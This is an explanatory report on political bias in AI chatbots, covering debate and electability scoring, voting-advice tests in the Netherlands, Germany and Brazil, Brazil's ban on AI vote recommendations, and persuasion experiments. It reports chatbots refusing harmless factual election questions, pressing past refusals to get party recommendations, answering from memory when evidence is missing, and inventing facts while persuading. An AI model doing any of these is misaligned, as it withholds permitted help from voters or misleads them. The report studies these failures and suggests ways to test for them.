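The result depended on the comparison. Most models fell between the two parties in Congress on the main left–right scale, but every model was to the left of the court's moderate conservatives and, on the survey, on the Democratic side of the voters' scale.

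A model's average position can look moderate because strong liberal and conservative positions cancel out. On one of the study's scales, 0 is the average strong Democrat, 1 is the average strong Republican, and the median voter is at about 0.30. A model that scored −0.1 on healthcare, 0.0 on immigration, 0.3 on taxes and 1.0 on policing would average 0.30, about the same as the median voter, yet it would match strong Democrats on immigration and strong Republicans on policing. Mistral Large came close to this pattern, with liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all the models, though, strong positions were far from cancelling out. About half of the models' positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

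An average can also hide slant in debate ratings. If a model marks down one party's answers on immigration and the other's on policing, the label-swap test may show an average shift near zero. The slant will reappear when half of a debate is about immigration. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a similar pattern when LLMs graded texts labelled with different authors. Claude's average preference for texts labelled as the work of rival companies' models was 0.28 points, but on a text about chess it was 0.77. The newsroom should therefore calculate the shift for each debate topic as well as overall, with enough answers on each topic.

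Aldahoul and colleagues then tested whether a model's political lean affects the people who use it. Their 1,523 American participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Before considering each proposal, they were randomly assigned to have no chat or a three-minute chat with one of three kinds of model. The first kind was instructed to argue for one side. The second was known to lean one way on the topic but was instructed only to stay on the subject. The third was balanced.

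Models instructed to argue a side moved opinions toward that side by about 10.6 percentage points more than models left to talk naturally. The natural chats had no detectable effect, and the margin of error ruled out even the smallest effect the team had decided in advance would matter. The study's average effect of 3.5 points therefore came from the instructed models.

This is good evidence that a measurable lean can leave people's opinions unchanged, but weaker evidence that a slanted debate score is harmless. The participants discussed policies, gave their opinions immediately after one short chat, and never saw a verdict on a candidate. A published score of "7 to 5" is also more like an argument for one side than a neutral conversation.

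### Equally qualified but less electable

A model's ratings of candidates on paper can be accurate and unfair at once. *Algorithmic Electability* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 candidate profiles that had the same qualifications but differed in sexual orientation, gender identity and leadership style. Six widely used LLMs rated them in separate sessions for electability, leadership, competence, political strength and overall quality. There were 540 evaluations in total, five of each profile by each model.

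*Algorithmic Electability and Democratic Representation*, a paper on what appears to be the same experiment, found that the models often rated candidates who departed from conventional expectations of a leader as equally qualified but less likely to win. The size of the difference varied considerably by model. *Artificial Judgment* (2026) found a consistent electability penalty for LGBTQ candidates whether the profile concerned the economy, education, crime or national security. The penalty in competence ratings was smaller, and leadership scores did not differ significantly.

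Some real voters impose a similar penalty. Northwestern University's *Many more US voters support gay candidates* (2026) describes two experiments in which nearly 2,600 people rated invented candidates from their own party. The researcher used software to make some candidates' faces slightly more feminine or their voices higher. Support for gay candidates had grown, but only for those who looked and acted straight. A model that gives an effeminate gay man a lower electability score may therefore be predicting voters' behaviour correctly.

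### Four meanings of "neutral"

Whether that lower score is a slant depends on what "neutral" means. People use the word in at least four ways.

| Meaning | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for both sides | Compare the parties' averages | Penalises the side that performed better |
| Equal treatment of equal arguments | Swap the labels | Misses criteria that suit one party's style |
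| Agreement with experts | Compare with a panel's scores | Experts disagree and have their own leanings |
| Agreement with the public | Compare with polls or votes | Reproduces voters' prejudices |

If two candidates have identical records but one is an effeminate gay man, equal treatment requires giving both the same electability score, say 6, while agreement with the public requires giving him a lower one, say 5. No adjustment to the model can satisfy both requirements. In a debate where one candidate answers the questions and the other evades them, equal scores would hide the evasion, experts would probably score the evasive candidate lower, and the public might split along party lines.

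A centrist model does not necessarily represent a country's voters. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the 38 statements of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting-advice tool to several open-weight models and placed the models on the left–right seating plan of the Bundestag. Their positions ranged from about 9 percent left of centre for the smallest model to 22 percent for the largest, while the newly elected parliament was 37 percent right of centre. A model placed exactly in the centre would still have been well to the left of the voters' choice.

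The right definition of an unbiased rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A debate score is meant to judge performance, so it should at least treat candidates equally, and a panel of experts can check whether its criteria make sense. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) describes LLMs summarising manifestos and placing parties on defined policy scales, a use for which expert judgment is the natural standard. An electability score is meant to predict votes, so agreement with the public is the only suitable standard.

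An electability score from an AI model is not fit to publish, because party officials and donors may use it to decide whom to back, and a candidate without money or a nomination will then fail as predicted. A newsroom that needs to report a candidate's chances can cite polls, which at least record what voters said about that candidate. If it asks a model, it should have electability and competence rated separately, because an overall score would mix voters' prejudice into a judgment of ability.

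### How the companies test their own models

Developers have considerable influence over a model's slant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, and the assistants were near the average strong Democrat.

In July 2025, a US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn.

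According to The Decoder, OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal through neutral to conservative. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reported that the models stayed nearly objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When they were biased, they usually expressed a personal opinion, covered the sides unequally or used language that inflamed the user further. GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than earlier models.

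OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 5 percent are political, the low end of Nagler's range for chatbot queries, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.2 percent, which is still low but twenty times the published figure.

Anthropic tests models for political slant with paired prompts, such as one asking for the case for a Democratic health policy and another asking for the case for the Republican one. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether both replies had similar depth and evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused either request. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude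 Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6.

The obvious criticism is that each company writes the test, runs its own model on it and grades the results. The choice of grader can change the result. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, its biggest disagreement with the original grader was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent in a similar exercise with human graders. Anthropic took this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but it could also mean that the models make the same mistakes.

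Anthropic has answered part of the criticism. It published its prompts and grading instructions, ranked two competitors above its own models, and invited three outside groups to review how its models handle political conversations. It also acknowledged that its test focused on American politics, covered only single replies and used one of several possible definitions of bias.

In an outside study, Aldahoul and colleagues put real political questions from ChatGPT users to five other models and had three LLM judges classify the answers. At least two of the three judges called 17.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers liberal and 2.8 percent conservative, a net liberal lean of 14.8 points. The judges agreed only modestly, so the exact figure is uncertain. The same model scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test. Both results can be true, because a model may write equally good essays for either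 side on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question.

Neither company's published test had a model score a debate or rate a candidate, and a model that writes well for both sides may still score them unequally. A newsroom therefore still has to run the label swap on its own prompt. The version described above takes at most 400 scorings, including the repeats in step 5, few enough to rerun whenever the model version changes.

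## Handling voters' requests for voting advice

When a voter asks a chatbot whom to vote for, the answer goes straight to the voter and nobody else sees it, so no editor can run a label swap on it first, as one can with a debate score. The chatbot's operator therefore has to decide beforehand what kind of answer it will give.

### Four possible answers

A chatbot can refuse, describe all the options, match the voter's stated views to parties, or recommend a party or candidate.

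Refusing to recommend a candidate is the easiest policy to explain. In March 2026, testers from ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked Meta AI, the chatbot inside WhatsApp and Instagram, for the best candidate for president of Brazil (*Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?*, 2026). It replied that the choice was personal and offered election dates and general information. A refusal doesn't push anyone towards a party, and outsiders can easily check whether the company keeps to the policy. But it leaves the voter without help, and the chatbot may also refuse harmless questions. When the testers asked who was running for president, Meta AI replied that it had found no specific information about that year's candidates.

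Persistent prompting can also overcome an LLM's refusal to give voting advice. OpenAI announced before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". In trials for *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, LLMs usually recommended a party when the researchers pressed them.

A description tells the voter what each party proposes, for example on rents, and leaves the voter to weigh the proposals. The drawback is that the chatbot has to choose which parties or candidates to list and in what order. In the Brazilian tests, three minor presidential candidates rarely appeared because the chatbots focused on the poll leaders. Descriptions can also be inaccurate. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which AI voting tools departed from parties' official positions in 25 to 54 percent of cases.

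Matching a voter's views to party positions, as voting advice applications do, spares the voter from reading a dozen manifestos. But the choice of issues can decide the result. The Lausanne Declaration also calls for the matching rule to be published, and an LLM that does the matching in its own way has no rule to publish.

A chatbot can recommend a particular party or candidate, but this answer has the weakest case of the four. The best argument for allowing it is that friends and newspapers freely give such advice. However, a newspaper signs its endorsement, its readers know its leanings, and its rivals can reply. A chatbot can give the same advice to millions of people in private, and it may also adjust the advice to whatever the user seems to want to hear.

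Real answers often mix these types. In March, Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, told a Brazilian user that it did not endorse candidates, then listed the main contenders with their poll figures. A company that only checks whether its chatbot opens with a refusal will miss such cases.

### The Dutch test of October 2025

Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested how well chatbots match voters to parties. It gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral) the views of invented voters, asked for voting advice, and recorded which party came first. It compared this advice with that of two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

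In more than 56 percent of cases, the party ranked first was either Geert Wilders' radical-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the share was above 80 percent. Some parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched the party's positions exactly. The authority did not accuse the companies of doing this deliberately. It warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and urged the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it, in effect asking that the chatbots refuse such requests.

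The 56 percent figure looks too high, but how much too high depends on the mix of voters in the test. If the invented voters were spread evenly over a dozen parties, the two parties should have come first for about 17 percent of them. If they resembled the electorate, a fair figure would be nearer 31 percent, since the two parties went on to win 46 of the 150 seats.

StemWijzer and Kieskompas are imperfect benchmarks because they can give the same voter different results. They use different statements, and StemWijzer counts agreements while Kieskompas places voters and parties on a two-dimensional map. These differences matter little for the most damaging result, because if a voter agrees with the CDA on every statement, any sensible method will match that voter with the CDA.

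The test is also limited because its invented voters have complete and consistent opinions, while a real user may type one line about rents. The 56 percent figure combines results from four chatbots that behaved differently, and their makers have since replaced the models. The test is therefore good evidence that chatbots in 2025 matched voters badly, but weak evidence about any current chatbot.

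### A study in which the advice helped

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, published in November 2026, reaches a more favorable conclusion. Two political scientists at LUISS University in Rome used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 election, in which people rated their views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy from 1 to 11, and the importance of each issue to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash these ratings for 6,022 people who had voted, without their age or education, and told it to use the ratings to say which party each person should vote for. The uploaded files apparently also listed the party each person had voted for, which could have influenced the advice.

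They judged the advice by congruence, meaning how closely a voter's views match a party's positions, which they took from a survey of experts:

congruence = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

Suppose a voter places herself at 9 on immigration, 4 on climate and 6 on taxes, and rates the importance of these issues as 5, 3 and 1. Party A stands at 7, 6 and 5, so its congruence with her is −(5 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −17. Party B stands at 10, 10 and 4, so its congruence is −(5 × 1 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 2) = −25. If she voted for B and the model advises A, following the advice would gain her 8 points of congruence. The average gain in the study was 7.84, equivalent to moving about 1.5 steps closer to the party on an issue of the highest importance.

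Just over half the voters would have matched better with a party if they had followed Gemini's advice. For about a third, Gemini recommended the party they had already chosen, and for 12 percent the advice would have made the match worse. The gain was 43 percent larger for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Conventional voting advice applications mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot might help voters those applications don't reach.

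The design of the study favours this result. The researchers scored the votes on the same three issues that Gemini was given, but voters may have cared more about pensions, Ukraine or a party's leader. A voter who knowingly accepted a worse match on climate for the sake of pensions counts as someone the chatbot could have helped. Applying the formula above without a chatbot would also produce gains, because the formula picks the best match by definition. The researchers acknowledge that a gain on three issues does not mean a voter would be better off overall.

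The comparison with the formula is therefore more informative, and Gemini did less well on it. It recommended a different party from the formula to 32 percent of voters. It advised 29 percent of the 6,022 people in the sample to vote for the radical-right AfD. The formula would have recommended the AfD to 19 percent, and 15 percent reported voting for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to less than 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula, and hardly ever recommended BSW, a small party founded in 2024.

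Most of the mistakes stayed within one political camp. Gemini recommended the AfD to voters whom the formula would have matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and the Social Democrats to voters it would have matched with Die Linke. The Dutch authority found a similar pattern, with progressive voters directed to GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones to the PVV. A plausible cause is that LLMs' training data contains much more about some parties than about others. The researchers suggest this explanation for the AfD, but also that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. They could not establish which is right.

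The advice could therefore help most individual voters and still distort an election. A slightly poor match does one voter little harm, but errors that all favour the same party add up. The study also covers only one model, and its voters expressed their views as numbers. Real users phrase their views loosely, and a chatbot may also draw on their earlier conversations. People with little interest in politics may find it hardest to say what they want, so the extra benefit for them remains unproven in practice.

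### What an accurate description requires

Matching and describing both depend on getting the parties' positions right. Peters and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure how well LLMs do this for the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They require three things of an answer, which together they call epistemic modesty:

- Faithfulness, meaning that the answer represents the source accurately and adds nothing.
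- Impartiality, meaning that it neither praises nor criticises the party, and neither sharpens nor softens its language.
- Epistemic calibration, meaning that the answer is as certain as the evidence allows and no more.

They also require even-handedness, so that an LLM meets these standards equally well for every party.

In each test, the LLM received a party's name, a policy statement from Wahl-O-Mat or StemWijzer, and a short passage in which the party explained its position, and had to describe that position. The researchers repeated the test with the passage removed, made vague, contradicted by an added passage from a rival party, placed among four irrelevant ones, or replaced with the view of a party at the other end of the spectrum. Three smaller LLMs judged the answers by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained unsupported claims.

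The three models, tested in May and June 2026, scored well overall on the German election, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 91.8 percent, GPT-5.4 at 91.3 and Qwen3.6 Flash at 86.6. They did best on impartiality, at 98 percent, and worst on calibration, at 85. The average score was 97 percent when the evidence was clear, and irrelevant or swapped passages lowered it by at most a point. It fell to 86 percent when the passage was missing, 85 when it was vague and 80 when the passages contradicted each other.

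The reasons for these drops matter to anyone who builds a voting tool. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen. The prompt did not forbid answering from memory, but it is reasonable to count it as a failure because voters can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and an LLM's memory goes out of date when a party changes its position after training.

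When passages were vague, the LLMs told the user that the evidence was unclear in only 61 percent of cases, and about a quarter of the answers contained something the passage did not support. When passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever came first. In the Dutch test the models scored higher and did not favour the first passage, but the rankings of the models and of the conditions by difficulty were the same.

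Differences between parties were small when the evidence was clear and larger when it was poor. When given no passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other German parties because it often answered from memory. The LLMs also toned down political language, especially that of the AfD and Die Linke. GPT-5.4 did this less when the researchers replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A". Describing every party in the same mild tone makes radical parties sound closer to the centre than they are, even though it may look neutral.

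Peters and colleagues did not have people check the LLM judges, which agreed least about whether an answer softened a party's language. The scoring also penalizes a small unsupported detail as heavily as an invented policy. The test covers single questions about one party, so a high score does not show that a model can compare parties or match a voter to a party.

Still, the results suggest that it would be sensible for the LLM to explain the questions and for a published formula to do the matching, using positions that the parties have confirmed. Researchers have already tried chatbots that clarify the statements in voting advice applications, according to *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* Voters can ask what "salience" or "net migration" means, and anyone can still recalculate the result. If the tool has no confirmed position for a party on an issue, it should tell the user and leave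 that issue out of the score.

### Brazil's ban

In January 2026, Cármen Lúcia, president of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), warned that chatbots could "contaminate" the October election, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The court held a public hearing in February and on 2 March unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amended its rules on election campaigning.

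The new clause prohibits companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions. It also prohibits them from giving opinions, indicating a preference, recommending a vote or favouring anyone "directly or indirectly", including through automated replies. Both prohibitions apply even when the user asks for advice. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the changes, justified them by saying that algorithms should not interfere in how voters make up their minds. Another article requires internet companies to write a compliance plan with measurable indicators and deadlines, on terms set by the court's president.

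Of the four answers, the clause clearly rules out recommending and almost certainly rules out matching, since naming the closest party means suggesting or prioritising it. Refusing does not breach it. Describing is harder to judge, because a chatbot that names twelve candidates has to put one of them first, which could count as prioritising that candidate.

### Why the share of rankings rose after the ban

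The institute in Rio tested seven chatbots in March, before the court published the rule, and again in May, about two months afterwards. In both rounds it opened a new free account with each service and asked every question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. It asked, for example, "Whom should I vote for?", who was the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, and which presidential candidate was best on crime.

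ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), the report on the May round, gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, so the figures don't support the conclusion that the ban backfired. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. In early April, Meta replaced the Llama model behind its chatbot with a new one called Muse, and the chatbot stopped refusing political questions. The institute names the new model as a likely cause. A company can undo its own policy in this way without anyone deciding to break the law.

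The test was also small. Only eleven questions per round concerned candidates, so ChatGPT's apparent rise from 82 to 91 percent reflects a change in a single answer. Each round produced 77 such answers in all. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error for the difference between the rounds would be about 14 points, more than the 12-point rise. Other companies may also have updated their chatbots between March and May.

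The definition of ranking matters more. The institute found that the court had not made clear what its four verbs cover, and that there was no settled case law. It therefore treated any ordering of candidates as prohibited, whatever the criterion. When a user asked Claude in May for the best candidate for president, it replied that it would not be appropriate to name one. It then summarised recent polls, with Lula first and Flávio Bolsonaro second. Under the institute's rule, such a list counts as a ranking, just as a direct endorsement does.

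Some answers went much further. Asked about crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" that singled out Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best record of reducing violence in a state. Asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity instead called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name, citing his 82.5 percent chance on Polymarket, a foreign betting site, just after Brazil had banned trading in election bets. DeepSeek refused to recommend anyone for São Paulo and sent the user to the electoral courts' websites. Separate counts for endorsements, poll-based lists and other lists would have shown how much of the 78 percent was serious.

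The same reports contain firmer evidence about accuracy. In both rounds, about 4 percent of answers contained factual errors. In March, Perplexity denied that Brazil had a presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed a social organisation as a presidential candidate. The errors in May were milder, such as giving a politician's former party as the current one. The share of answers that referred to official sources rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent, mostly because chatbots added a closing line that pointed to the electoral court. Gemini added such a line to answers that still ranked candidates.

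To isolate the effect of the ban, the testers would have needed a comparison, such as asking the same chatbots the same questions about an election in a country without a ban. If rankings had risen by 12 points there too, the new models would be the likely cause.

### Objections, and the months before the vote

The institute supports the court's concern but argues that a rule alone does not change how platforms behave. It wants continued monitoring, more openness from the companies about how they shape answers, and better public data for chatbots to draw on.

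A broader objection is that voters have a right to seek and receive information as well as a right to form opinions without manipulation. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, the National Democratic Institute's guide for citizen election observers, cites international standards for both rights and urges observers to resist regulation that could undermine freedom of expression. Someone who asks a chatbot which party wants lower taxes is seeking information, and a company that fears the court may refuse to answer. The German study suggests that voters with the least interest in politics would then lose the most.

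Namfrel objected to a proposed ban in the Philippines, saying that technology changes faster than rules and that election officials lack the expertise to enforce them. These objections also apply to Brazil. Meta changed its model about a month after the court's vote.

The court could address part of the criticism while keeping the ban on recommendations. It could state that a chatbot may list all registered candidates in a neutral order, such as by ballot number, and describe each one's official programme at similar length. Companies would then know how to comply, and testers would know what to count.

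Compliance did not improve over the winter. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* reported that the main AI tools were still breaking the rule in pre-election tests. A fourth round in July covered the races for governor in all 27 states and found rankings in 90 percent of answers, as Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported in August. That figure is not directly comparable with May's 78 percent, because the earlier rounds covered only five states, and chatbots may rank candidates for governor more readily than candidates for president. Still, the companies had not broadly complied, at least under the institute's strict definition.

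By then, the federal prosecution service had signed an agreement with the institute, in May, to develop a method for monitoring AI tools and to train prosecutors and journalists in the court's AI rules (MPF, 2026). *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) presented the July figures as a joint study by the service and the institute. On the same day, 25 August, *MPF e TSE apertam o cerco contra desinformação por inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) described the prosecutors and the court as cracking down on AI disinformation.

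The court also began answering voters' questions itself. According to Peduzzi (2026), in *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições*, it launched ChatVote in September. This AI assistant answers questions about the election in plain language on the court's website and in its voter app. The launch came seven months into the ban and eleven days before the first round on 4 October.

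ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* website collects chatbot answers about the presidential race and all the races for governor every day. Researchers, journalists and public institutions can request the archive, which covers the last weeks of the campaign. If the pressure in August worked, the share of ranked answers in the archive should fall from September onwards. The daily records would also show whether a change came when the court acted or when a company released a new model.

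### Testing chatbots from outside

Election observers can run tests like these without the companies' help. NDI wrote its guide for volunteer groups with small budgets, and one chapter covers chatbots, including how to define the task, collect and analyse answers, and plan time and staff. The guide's general advice is to choose a narrow scope and use local knowledge of language and politics. NDI also advises observers not to assume the worst, and to report what works as well as what fails.

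For voting advice, the Dutch, German and Brazilian tests suggest the following procedure.

1. Decide what counts before collecting anything. Write a codebook with the four answers as categories, and record separately which names come first and which are missing. Two people should code each answer independently, as with the campaign adverts.
2. Choose the chatbots that voters use, and test the free versions in the language voters speak. The version that companies sell to programmers can behave differently from the public app.
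3. Ask the questions that voters ask, such as "Whom should I vote for?", and include factual ones, to see whether refusals spread to them.
4. Build voters with a known answer. Take a party's own positions from a voting advice application, present them as the user's views, and see whether the chatbot names that party. Do this equally often for every party, and shuffle the issues each time.
5. Use a new account and a new conversation for each question, and save the full answer with the date, the time and the model's name.
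6. Repeat the test at fixed intervals, and after any model update. Put the same questions about a foreign election as a comparison.

With ten parties and 20 invented voters for each, a perfect chatbot would rank every party first 20 times. If two parties together come first 56 percent of the time, they are ranked first for 112 of the 200 voters instead of 40. The observers should also report the result for each party, because a chatbot that correctly matches 19 of the 20 voters for a large party but only 3 of the 20 for a small one is clearly slanted. Testing four chatbots with 200 voters each would take 800 conversations, or 40 hours at three minutes each, which four volunteers could manage over two weekends.

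Comparisons over time need more answers than the Brazilian tests had. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 66 to 78 percent, observers would need about 215 answers in each round. Asking each of seven chatbots the eleven questions three times would produce 231. But a chatbot's answers to the same question resemble one another, so it is better to word each question three ways than to repeat it verbatim.

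Observers should also test LLMs with contradictory or missing information, since Peters and colleagues found that LLMs fail most often in those cases. For example, they might ask for a party's position on an issue it has published nothing about. The correct reply is that no position is available.

Tests on new accounts can miss the effect of memory. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, so a voter who has chatted with the same assistant for a year may get different advice than a new user would. Observers can test for this by putting the same political question to two accounts, one used for a week to discuss hunting and farm prices and the other to discuss cycling and rents. To learn what real voters are told, observers need volunteers who will share their own conversations.

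## Estimating how far an AI assessment can move voters

The harm done by a chatbot that sends too many people to one party, or a newsroom that publishes a slanted score, depends partly on how many votes it changes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a public AI rating or forecast changed votes in a real election. The nearest evidence is an experiment that Germann and colleagues ran in 2024 inside a British voting advice application, which did not use AI. Estimates therefore have to draw on experiments, research on polls and surveys of chatbot use.

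### Three routes to a changed vote

Persuasion is the most obvious route. A chatbot or article gives a voter reasons to prefer one candidate.

A forecast can also move voters by changing what they expect to happen. They may then join the likely winner (the bandwagon effect), rally to the likely loser (the underdog effect), abandon a candidate with no chance, or stay at home.

An assessment can also influence a vote through the information it includes. Even without endorsing anyone, a summary of five candidates' housing policies focuses voters on housing and determines which proposals they see.

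One text can work in all three ways. A debate score of "7 to 5" gives readers a reason to prefer the winner and a clue about who will win the election, and it draws their attention to debating skill. Most studies look at one of these at a time.

### Persuasion in conversation

Two large experiments on persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) during the 2024 campaign, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

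*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study and dealt with policies. British adults rated their agreement with a statement, talked to one of 19 LLMs for nine minutes on average, and rated it again.

| | Lin and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | 76,977 in the UK |
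| Subject | Candidates | 707 policy issues |
| Comparison | A model for one candidate against a model for the other | A persuasive chat against none |
| Effect on a 100-point scale | 2.9 in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | 9.4 on average |
| Share left after a month | About a third (US) | 36 to 42 percent (GPT-4o) |

The effects are not directly comparable. The American figure of 2.9 is the gap between two groups that models pushed in opposite directions, so each model moved its group by about half that on average. Opponents of a model's candidate moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

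Vote intentions are closer to actual votes. After a chat with the pro-Harris model, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points. The pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

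Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and opinions moved furthest on this question, which many people had probably thought little about. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against it. An AI assessment of an obscure local race may therefore sway voters more than one of a presidential election.

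It is less certain that the effects last than the headline figure of a third suggests. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later and estimated that they had kept 34 percent of their initial change, or 25 percent if everyone who did not return had reverted completely. When they simply compared the two groups' candidate preferences at that point, the difference was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out zero.

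### What made the models persuasive

In both studies, models persuaded people mainly by presenting facts. When Lin and colleagues told models to argue without facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and found that telling the model to supply information worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

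The extra facts were often wrong. Fact-checkers and a search-enabled model rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when it had instructions to use information. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model that the researchers told to invent evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai note that in the *Nature* study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

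Conversation seems to make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found a chat 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's study is larger and so better able to detect a gain of three points, but both found that a plain written message can persuade, so a newspaper's AI-written analysis could affect readers without a chat window.

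In 2026, an overlapping team tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders on British policy issues (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The AI systems beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6, although the debaters had been paid to research the issues and had picked the ones they expected to argue best. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods did not close the gap. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words at a human pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

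This confirms the main result of the *Science* study with current models, though it doesn't show how far they would shift views of candidates. It also suggests that a chatbot giving brief answers would move voters less than one sending 300 words at a time. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more.

### Why ordinary use probably moves people less

The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. When the 43-model study let models talk naturally about policy, it found no detectable effect on opinions. The experimental effects are therefore closer to an upper limit than to the typical effect of asking a chatbot an ordinary question. A chatbot that names the best party falls somewhere between natural conversation and deliberate persuasion, because a recommendation is an argument for one side.

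Participants also had reasons to keep reading. Researchers paid them, and in the *Nature* study they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign, people can close the window, and they also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news.

The last difference could work the other way, because people who expect an argument can be on guard against it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Voters may be less resistant to a score that a newsroom presents as a neutral measurement than to an argument from a chatbot whose purpose they know. Nobody has compared the two directly.

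### Forecasts and expectations

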